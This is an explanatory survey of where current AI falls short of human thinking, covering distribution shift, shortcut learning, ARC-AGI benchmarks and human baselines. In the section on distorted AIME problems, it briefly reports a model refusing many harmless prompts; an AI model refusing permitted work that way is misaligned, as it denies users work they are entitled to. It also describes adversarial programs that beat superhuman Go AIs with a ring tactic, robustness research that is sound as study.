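# Where current AI falls short of human thinking: generalisation, revising world models, self-assessment and recovery from failure

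## What does it mean to compare AI with human thinking?

Research that compares artificial intelligence (AI) with human thinking gives people and machines the same tasks and tries to infer from their results which abilities each has. The results are usually uneven. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of a programming contest and contributed to computer-checked advances in mathematics. Yet models from more than one company struggled with a question about how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test built from questions that most people find easy. The date of a comparison matters because a weakness of one year's frontier models, the most capable general models at the time, has often disappeared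 by the next.

Much of the debate about what AI still lacks concerns four abilities: coping with unfamiliar situations, revising its understanding of how things work, judging its own competence, and finding another approach when the first fails.

### Four abilities in one kitchen

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a "coffee test" in which a machine must enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) cites the test because it requires adapting to an unfamiliar place. A cook must adapt in a similar way, but for longer, on a first evening in someone else's restaurant.

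A cook who knows how to fry fish can apply that skill on an unfamiliar stove. This is generalisation, which for a machine means performing well on cases that were not in its training data. A new case may still closely resemble the training data. It is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different range or mix of situations, as when a cook who learned on gas at sea level first uses an induction hob in the mountains.

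Then a pan scorches on medium heat. The cook arrived assuming that medium heat was safe. That assumption was part of the cook's world model, an internal representation of how an environment works that supports prediction and planning. Dropping the assumption is belief revision, which means changing a conclusion when new evidence counts against it.

A cook who is asked for a soufflé has to decide whether to promise one. This takes metacognition, the monitoring and regulating of one's own thinking, and in particular in-advance confidence, an estimate of success made before the attempt. Such estimates can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of success. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to the cases one gets right than to those one gets wrong. If a cook gives every dish a 70% chance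 of success and 70% of them succeed, the estimates are perfectly calibrated but show no discrimination.

A fallback strategy is what a system does when its main approach fails: switching method, retreating to a safe state, asking for help or stopping. If a cook's soufflé collapses and the guests still need to be fed, the cook needs the other three abilities as well. The cook has to notice that the soufflé has fallen, trace the failure to an oven that runs cold, and estimate what the kitchen can still produce in twenty minutes. If the cook blames the eggs instead, the next soufflé will fail in the same oven.

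*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) catalogues mental faculties for testing AI. It lists noticing and correcting errors under metacognition, but the ability to switch between ways of thinking under "executive functions", alongside planning. A test of recovery from failure therefore draws on several faculties at once, and a low score does not show which of them failed.

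### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple calculations. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes its basic training as a guessing exercise in which the network receives a passage with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to make the missing word more probable. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", for example, "deserved" should become likely and "grapes" unlikely. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had about 175 billion weights. After this basic training, developers train the model further on conversation, with human workers picking the best of several replies.

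After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, but its context changes from one use to the next. The context is the text and images the model is given, together with its own output so far. Models can adapt to information in the context, such as examples of a new rule or format, without any change to the weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the context does. Continual learning means acquiring lasting new knowledge or skills after training without losing old ones, as when a cook still knows about the cold oven a month later.

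Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their developers train them with reinforcement learning, which strengthens chains of steps that end in answers a program can check. The benefit is large but uneven. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of four close variants and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly on every one of four tries. Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, did this for 8.0% of families without written reasoning and 44.7% with a high allowance of it. For the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, going from low to high effort raised the figure from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about images.

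An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and sees their results. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that SARBLOH, an agent system for the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 test, averaged 63.5% with its briefing and map on and 59.4% with them off. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may account for part of the gap. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system because that is what people use, but they concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator.

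Tools and feedback do not guarantee recovery. For *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), Mineault, Griffiths and Escola asked three models from late 2025 (GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) to build a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. None managed it reliably in ten tries. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but then fill it with impossible positions. In follow-up sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the researchers repeatedly pointed out the errors, but the agent kept using the same failing method, even though the page already loaded a chess library that could have checked every position. The researchers expected later models to fix this particular fault, and their larger argument does not depend on it.

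If each of a task's *n* steps succeeds with probability *p* and nobody repairs mistakes, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a task of a hundred steps succeeds 37% of the time. If the risk of failure is the same at every step, the tasks that a system completes half the time should be about three times as long as those it completes four times in five. Mineault and colleagues estimated the actual factor using data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can handle. They found a factor of about five for frontier models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos of 2026, and 25 for people. People's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, which they attribute partly to people noticing and correcting errors. That is plausible, but the success rate would also fall slowly in a group of people with unequal skill, so the curve alone is not enough to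 establish the cause. From GPT-4 to Mythos, the length of task that models complete half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, mostly because single steps fail less often, according to this analysis.

### Performance and competence

A failed test can have causes other than a missing ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) draws on Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, the knowledge a system has, and performance, what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists show them objects that float without support, they stare longer, as though surprised. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He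 learned some words but never acquired the grammar.

Firestone proposed treating machines in the same way, by giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or fitting the task to each. In one of his cases, image classifiers labelled patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", but they had no way to answer "none of these". When people had to choose from the same sort of list, they chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict. In another case, the difference remained after every adjustment: nine image networks stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task that people find trivial. All these were image networks from before 2020, so the cases support the method but are weak evidence about current models.

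The gap between knowledge and answers also appears inside networks, where encoded information may not reliably reach the output. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a network had to sort boards into categories that depended on a sum. A probe, a simple tool that reads the network's internal activity, could recover the sum on 97–98% of boards, yet the network still misclassified boards whose sums were near the cut-offs between categories.

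Success on a test can also mislead. The Yale Review describes a 2018 neural network that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often contained a ruler. A more common problem is contamination, where the training data contains the test questions or near copies of them. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Test-makers therefore keep questions secret. Kelly and colleagues, for example, published only 112 of their 544 questions.

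### Which people, under which conditions?

Whether an AI reaches "human level" depends on which people it is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and who work with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. Actual baselines vary widely. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tested ten members of the public on each game, ranked those who finished a level by the number of actions they took, and used the upper-median finisher as the standard, which leaves out people who never finished that level. *VISTA* (2026) notes that another game benchmark, GameWorld, has two human players, both computer science graduate students.

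Some studies compare AI with experts instead. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests skill in designing experiments, paid 24 researchers to read up on their subject for 4 to 16 hours, and the score to beat is the best human attempt at each task. METR's study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), paid professionals bonuses for success and speed, and based its task times on the 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460. An AI system that beats the TasteVal baseline has outperformed the best of at least two prepared specialists, while one that beats the public baseline has outperformed a fairly typical person who finished.

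Effort affects people's scores at every level of skill. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, requires test-makers to state how much time and which resources people had, because a poorly motivated or badly equipped group makes the human baseline too low. The choice of questions can raise the baseline. In *Humanity's First Exam*, individual raters answered 80.3% of the candidate questions correctly, and 90.8% after the researchers removed ambiguous questions and those that too few raters solved.

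In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the conditions alone can change a comparison between AI and people. They first checked 101 reports that introduced tests of questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human score, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants. They then put 960 such questions to 153 people. Participants who saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right, while those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first group and 6 beat the second. On one test of small details in large pictures, the published human score was 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants, who could not zoom in, reached 60.6% at best.

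Critics of AI can get this comparison wrong as easily as enthusiasts can. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging other minds by an inflated idea of what people can do, a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". People make mistakes too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, when four raters were asked about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

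### Jagged capability

Even a fair comparison on one task reveals less about a machine's other abilities than it would about a person's. Researchers call AI capability "jagged" because a model can succeed at one problem and fail at another that looks similar or easier. People are uneven too, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as jagged only where its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern. For each task, it subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation, the typical spread of people's scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above the average on the competition and 0.47 above it on the puzzles.

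Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks, and it fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two models. Two tasks are too few for a detailed profile, and the human averages come from different groups, experts for mathematics and a more general group for the puzzles. The peak in mathematics would be higher if it were measured against ordinary adults. A single total doesn't show how much abilities vary. *A Definition of AGI* scored GPT-5 at 57% of the abilities of a well-educated adult, a figure that combines strong general knowledge with a severe deficit in storing long-term memories.

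This is why exams designed for people transfer badly to AI. A bar exam works because someone who can answer its questions can usually do related legal work, and because no candidate has memorised a large part of the internet. Neither assumption is safe for a language model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the types of question that were harder for people tended to be easier for 18 models from 2026, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 categories. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had particular trouble counting objects. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, which exaggerates the models' failures but does not obviously explain why the order of difficulty was reversed.

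Models are also uneven across near-identical questions. The best performer, GPT-6.2 Astra, got at least one answer right in every family of four question variants, but got all sixteen answers right in only 92.4% of families. Claude Opus 5.5 got all sixteen right in 63.0% of families, a figure that refusals to answer lowered by a few points. Among the twelve strongest models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four variants, and failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others.

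## How well does AI cope with situations unlike its training?

A machine-learning system's test score is a good guide to how it will perform on new cases if they come from the same source as the cases it learned from. Accuracy can fall sharply, without warning, when the new cases come from somewhere else. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift.

### The formal problem

Write *x* for an input, such as a photograph, and *y* for its correct label, such as "cow". Training draws pairs of inputs and labels from a distribution *P* and searches for a model *f* that makes few errors on them:

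error on *P* = the probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* when (*x*, *y*) comes from *P*

Users then apply *f* to pairs from another distribution, *Q*. They care about the error on *Q*, which training never measured. Developers usually hold back part of their data for testing, but that part also comes from *P*, so a good result on it is weak evidence that *f* will do well on *Q*.

The distribution *P* has two parts: how often each input occurs, *P*(*x*), and how likely each label is for a given input, *P*(*y*|*x*). In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking them to labels does not, as when a speech recogniser trained on quiet recordings is used in traffic. In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the inputs typical of each label do not. During an epidemic, for example, a disease that used to explain one cough in a hundred may explain one in five, although the cough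 sounds the same. A model that learned to attribute most coughs to the common cold will then miss many cases. In concept shift, the rule linking inputs to labels changes, as when a new law changes the tax owed on a given income.

The standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training example by *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*), so an input four times as common in *Q* as in *P* counts four times. This doesn't work for inputs that never occur in *P*, because there are no examples to weight. The model's answer then depends entirely on how it extends what it learned from other inputs. Weighting can't fix concept shift either, because the old labels are now wrong.

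Outsiders can seldom prove that a question is out of distribution for a language model, because the training data covers much of the internet and developers rarely publish it. Researchers get around this by inventing artificial languages, altering familiar problems, or training an opponent to search for weaknesses.

### Shortcuts

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cow and camel photos, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A rule based only on the background is right 95% of the time. A rule based on the animal's shape might be right only 90% of the time, because some animals are far away or half hidden. Training that rewards only accuracy will favour the background rule. If only 10% of each animal are on their usual ground in a new set of photos, the background rule's accuracy falls to 10%, far worse than guessing at random, while the shape rule's accuracy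 stays at 90%.

The probability that an animal on grass is a cow has dropped from 95% to 10%. In the terms above, this is a severe concept shift for a model that uses only the background, but nothing relevant has changed for a model that uses shape. How much a shift harms a model therefore depends on which features the model uses.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues named this pattern in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Using the ruler to identify malignant skin lesions was one such shortcut. In another of their cases, a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the image, which helped because some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others. They argued that many seemingly unrelated failures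 share this cause, and that developers should routinely test on data from outside the training distribution.

Animals and people also take shortcuts when they learn. In one experiment, rats told the walls of a maze apart by smelling the paint. They had seemed to be using colour, which surprised researchers because rats see colour poorly. Students take a shortcut when they memorise facts for an exam without understanding them, and the exam often doesn't reveal this.

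### New combinations of familiar parts

Many new situations combine familiar parts in new ways. Someone who has just learned the verb "to vlog" immediately understands "vlog twice". This ability is called compositional generalisation, and critics have argued since the 1980s that neural networks lack it.

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Lake and Baroni tested the claim with SCAN, an artificial language of almost 21,000 commands. A network had to translate each command into a series of actions, so that "walk twice" became two walking actions. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best networks translated over 99% of the rest correctly. In another test, Lake and Baroni trained networks on "jump" only by itself, but on the other verbs in every kind of combination. These networks correctly translated only about 1% of commands such as "jump twice". Networks trained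 on commands that required short series of actions got, at best, about 21% right when the series were longer.

Five years later, the same two researchers partly answered the critics in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network*, published in *Nature*. They trained a standard network on a long stream of small puzzles. Each puzzle had its own made-up grammar, a few worked examples and some new phrases to interpret, so memorising what a word meant in one puzzle didn't help with the next. The trained network interpreted new phrases about as accurately as 25 human volunteers, who got roughly 80% right, and it made similar kinds of mistakes. Its error rate fell below 1% on SCAN's "jump" test, but it got everything wrong on the test with longer series of actions.

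The network had therefore learned to recombine words because it was trained to do so, and it still failed on commands longer than any it had practised. A large language model had passed the length test a year earlier. It had the necessary skill, but researchers gave it the plan. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues showed an OpenAI model 14 examples of how to break a command into smaller ones and solve those in order. The model then got at least 99% right on every version of SCAN, compared with 16% when the examples showed ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

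### An opponent that searches for weaknesses

In tests like SCAN, researchers choose *Q* in advance. A harder test lets an opponent choose it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it was a poor Go player in general and lost to human amateurs.

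In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacking program's main tactic is to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, although a moderately skilled person can see the danger. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur and one of the researchers, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. The tactic also worked on other leading Go programs.

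Defences have helped only partly. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on hand-built examples of the ring position, many rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers won between 78% and 91% of their games against the defended systems, mostly with new variations on the ring.

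The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the attackers practised for millions of games against an opponent that could not learn from its losses, and nobody has done that to a human champion. The result still shows that a system can play excellently on average while misunderstanding something basic about the game. This can happen because games between strong players almost never reach the positions that would reveal the misunderstanding.

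### Altered school mathematics

A simpler way to create unfamiliar cases is to edit familiar ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics questions, into templates with changeable names and numbers. A harder version added a remark that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

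Changing only the names and numbers barely affected the strongest models. GPT-4o scored 95.2% on the original collection and 94.9% on the variants. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered its score to 63.1% and lowered the score of o1-preview, the best reasoning model in the study, from 94.9% to 77.4%. Including examples in the prompt of how to solve the same problem without the remark did not reliably help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

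Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) weakened part of that case in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They repeated the test of changed names and numbers on 20 of the original open-weight models, and only eight showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. The changed questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and the harder arithmetic explained some of the remaining drops. They did not re-examine the effect of irrelevant remarks, where the drops were much bigger and harder to attribute to chance.

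Later models cope better with irrelevant remarks. Apple did not release the problems with such remarks from its 2024 study, according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, so newer tests use their own and the scores are only roughly comparable. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) started from the same 100 problems and added up to five levels of distraction. On a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered problems, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, stayed within about two points of their normal accuracy, while the older GPT-4o mini fell from 89% to 68%.

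Some frontier models from 2026 cope with much stranger alterations. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) distorted problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word, writing the text in zigzags, or mixing two problems together word by word. They always explained how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the distorted prompts, and open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

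Size and language also seem to matter. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting details to mathematics problems in Bangla, and even the reasoning models it tested, such as the fairly small Qwen 3-8B, lost 14 to 20 points.

The evidence on ordinary typing errors is less clear. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard slips lowered GPT-5.4's scores in its reasoning mode by an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop among the frontier systems tested, with school mathematics the worst affected. In Golsefid's study, however, misspellings hardly affected o4-mini's performance. Golsefid kept only misspelled versions that passed checks on their numbers and meaning, which may explain part of the difference.

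All four models Golsefid tested were poor at pointing out that a problem rested on an impossible premise. The three larger ones did so only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise calculated an answer, though they noticed missing essential information more than nine times in ten. None of the four was a 2026 frontier model. Children make the same mistake too: when French researchers around 1980 told primary pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age, about three-quarters combined the numbers and gave an age.

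### Humanity's First Exam

The newest models still sometimes answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one they were asked. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, this mistake accounted for about 8% of wrong answers. For example, a model gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote the exam's 544 questions, in 136 families of four variants, on elementary tasks such as counting objects, reading charts, sorting lists and following odd formatting rules. They asked 18 models each question six times, without tools.

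On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The human raters, who saw only the original question from each family, answered 90.8% correctly. When the models had to answer all four variants correctly on each of four tries, the top five averaged 85.8%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, came last with 18.6%.

Much of that fall is to be expected when a model has to get all four variants right. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.5% chance of answering an average question correctly on all four tries. If its failures on the four variants were unrelated, it would complete 0.975⁴, or about 90%, of the families, which is close to its actual 92.4%. By the same reasoning, a person who gets 90.8% of questions right would answer all four variants correctly, with one try at each, only 68% of the time. People's mistakes may well be concentrated in fewer families,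 which would raise that figure, but Kelly and colleagues gave the raters no variants and no second tries. The exam is therefore evidence that models are inconsistent, but not that people are more consistent.

Most of the errors involve images. The nine best models fully solved 83% to 97% of the text-only families but only 64% to 89% of those with images. An AI judge, Claude Fable 5.2, attributed 73% of wrong answers to faulty visual perception, and a second judge, from Google, attributed 72%. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). In 40% of the failures the judge examined, the answer was nearly right, either off by one or with a single wrong element.

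How the questions were selected affects all these numbers. An original question was included only if at least one of five models available in mid-2026 got it wrong in at least one of four tries, and at least three of four people solved it. A variant was included only if at least one of seven models got it wrong. This selection favours people in the comparison, and it means the exam can't show how often models fail on everyday questions. It probably also inflates the share of visual errors, since 58% of the selected questions include an image.

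Selection doesn't fully explain the failures, however. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, so nobody chose the questions to defeat those models in particular. The failures also cluster in a way chance would not produce. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. A manual check had found that variant clear and consistent with the other three variants.

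Other tests from late 2026 also point to vision as a source of failure. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual tasks and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to not inferring unstated facts, and 5% to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models tried each item three times, and all eight failed every attempt at 61.8% of the counting items. The eight did not include GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later.

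Models do at least as well as people on some visual skills. *FlowBench* (2026) tested models and people on distances between objects in photographs of real scenes. On questions such as how many objects lie within a given distance of another object, GPT-6 Astra got 85.6% right and people got 71.3%, though they answered partly different sets of questions.

### Robots among unfamiliar objects

For years, small changes in working conditions could make robots fail. Pumacay, Singh and colleagues tested this in *The Colosseum* (2024) by varying 14 features of simulated household tasks, including lighting, the colour of the target object and the number of other objects nearby. Single changes cut the success rates of five leading systems by 30% to 50%, and several changes at once cut them by at least 75%. Adding more objects was among the most harmful changes.

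*LIBERO-Plus* (2025), by Fei, Wang and colleagues, found a similar weakness in newer systems that combine a language model with robot control. Their success rate on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, was about 95%, but it dropped below 30% under modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position. Rewording the instructions made little difference because the systems largely ignored the instructions and repeated the movements that usually went with the scene, a shortcut like the one in the cow and grass example.

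Varied training helps. The company Physical Intelligence trained its 2025 model, π0.5, on data from many homes. Robots running it could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, although they did not always succeed. That brings them nearer to passing Wozniak's coffee test.

In *FLEX-π*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model to predict, along with its own next movements, how the scene will look, where its surfaces will lie in three dimensions and which objects it will contain. They reasoned that a robot that has learned about shape and objects will depend less on surface appearance. After about 500 hours of recorded demonstrations and some further training for each setting, the model succeeded on up to 99.2% of LIBERO tasks. On delicate real-world tasks with two arms, it succeeded two to six times as often as π0.5 and two other systems, in both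 familiar and unfamiliar conditions. These ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a sixfold gain could mean going from 10% to 60% or from 2% to 12%. Because the model had further training for each setting, the study also did not test whether a robot can do a new kind of task without preparation.

### How human generalisation differs

People and machines may reach the same answer on a new case in different ways. In *Aligning Generalization between Humans and Machines* (2025), a review of work in AI and cognitive science, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues argue that people tend to form abstract concepts from a few examples, combine them freely and apply them in quite different settings. Statistical learning finds patterns in very large numbers of examples. It can handle more data and more complicated patterns than any person could, but it is less reliable when the data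 changes. They recommend combining it with methods that use explicit knowledge or reason from individual past cases. This difference matters in practice because a person who works with an AI system will expect it to generalise as a colleague would, and will be surprised by where it fails.

In one kind of letter puzzle, abcd becomes abce and the solver must say what ijkl becomes. Most people answer ijkm, and so do language models. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then changed the order of the alphabet, for instance by swapping b and u, and asked for the next letter under the new order. People still did well, but every GPT model they tested got worse, according to Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the cause is disputed. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered puzzles require exact counting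 along an unfamiliar list, and that GPT-4 solved them once it could write and run code to do the counting. On that view, the models understood the analogy but could not keep track of their position in the list.

People also have trouble with altered scenes. *FlowBench* asked volunteers to imagine that something in a picture had moved. They got 84% of questions right when the movement left the answer unchanged, but 68.5% when it changed the answer. When the changed answer was about which objects were nearer or farther away, they got only 54% right, and every wrong answer was the one that had been correct before the movement.

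Humans are also worse at transfer than the contrast with machines suggests. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about one in ten students found it unaided. About three in ten found it after reading about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once, and about three-quarters did when told that the story might help. Many of the students had remembered the general's plan but had not thought of using it on the tumour.

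## Can AI learn an unfamiliar task as quickly as a person?

A system that fails an unfamiliar task at first may still learn it, but some systems need far more practice than others. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, based a definition of intelligence on this difference in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

### Chollet's measure

Chollet argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can obtain skill by supplying enough training data or by writing their own knowledge into a program. Suppose two players reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. Even that comparison is unfair if the first player already knew ten similar games. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what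 it knew beforehand and how much experience it had. In simplified form, the measure is an average over many tasks of

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much a system must work out for itself because its experience did not prepare it for the test cases. Prior knowledge and experience count only as far as they are relevant to the task. A system scores highly if it masters difficult new cases with little relevant knowledge or experience.

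Chollet defined these quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs. No general method exists for finding such programs, so nobody can calculate the exact score of a person or a language model. As a practical alternative, he created a set of 1,000 puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, for which everyone has very little relevant experience. The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical and that small collections can be counted.

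### One puzzle

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A simple puzzle in this style might first show a grid with a three-cell blue shape on the left and a six-cell red shape on the right, then a grid with only the red shape. Three rules fit this pair: keep the red shape, keep the shape on the right, or keep the larger shape.

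In the second pair, the red shape is again on the right but has only two cells, and the answer keeps a five-cell blue shape on the left. That rules out both "keep red" and "keep right". The third pair has four shapes, and the answer keeps the largest, which is yellow. The solver then gets a new grid with unfamiliar shapes and colours and must fill in the answer one cell at a time.

Real puzzles are usually harder. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the benchmark, describes one in which the solver sees two examples and must draw cyan diamonds symmetrically around red lines. Solvers have two attempts, and one wrong cell makes an answer wrong. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising other puzzles helps little.

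### The first two versions

AI systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the technical report on the newest version. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles, though the test used different ones. The higher-scoring version cost about $4,500 per puzzle, while about a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12.

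ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format, but its puzzles combine several steps or apply a rule differently depending on context. People need about five minutes to solve a typical one, up from 30 seconds. The best entry in that year's competition, which limited computing power, scored 24%. Without those limits, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% by February 2026. GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, a list kept by the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

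People also fail some of these puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. A New York University study of paid online workers found a lower average of about 77%. At least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which is what the usual claim that people can solve 100% of them means, but individual testers averaged about 60%. The best models had therefore probably overtaken the average tester by early 2026, although *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that it is unclear which set of puzzles the 60% describes.

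High scores on these two versions may partly reflect practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate millions of them, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. ARC Prize found a hint of this when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours, yet the model's written reasoning matched the numbers to the benchmark's colours, such as green for 3. The model had clearly been trained on many similar puzzles, though this doesn't show that it had been trained on the test puzzles themselves.

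### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games that come with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules, the controls and the goal. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. For example, a player might press a key, see a block move, find that it stops at grey cells, and learn what the goal was only when the level ends.

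The game waits between moves, so fast reflexes give no advantage. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules learned so far. Random play almost never gets past the first level. Twenty-five games are public, and ARC Prize keeps another 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for its competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly use different rules, so a score on the public games is weaker evidence of quick learning.

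The score depends on how many actions a player takes, because actions are how a player gains experience of the game. Thinking between actions is free. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the AI system takes, then

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

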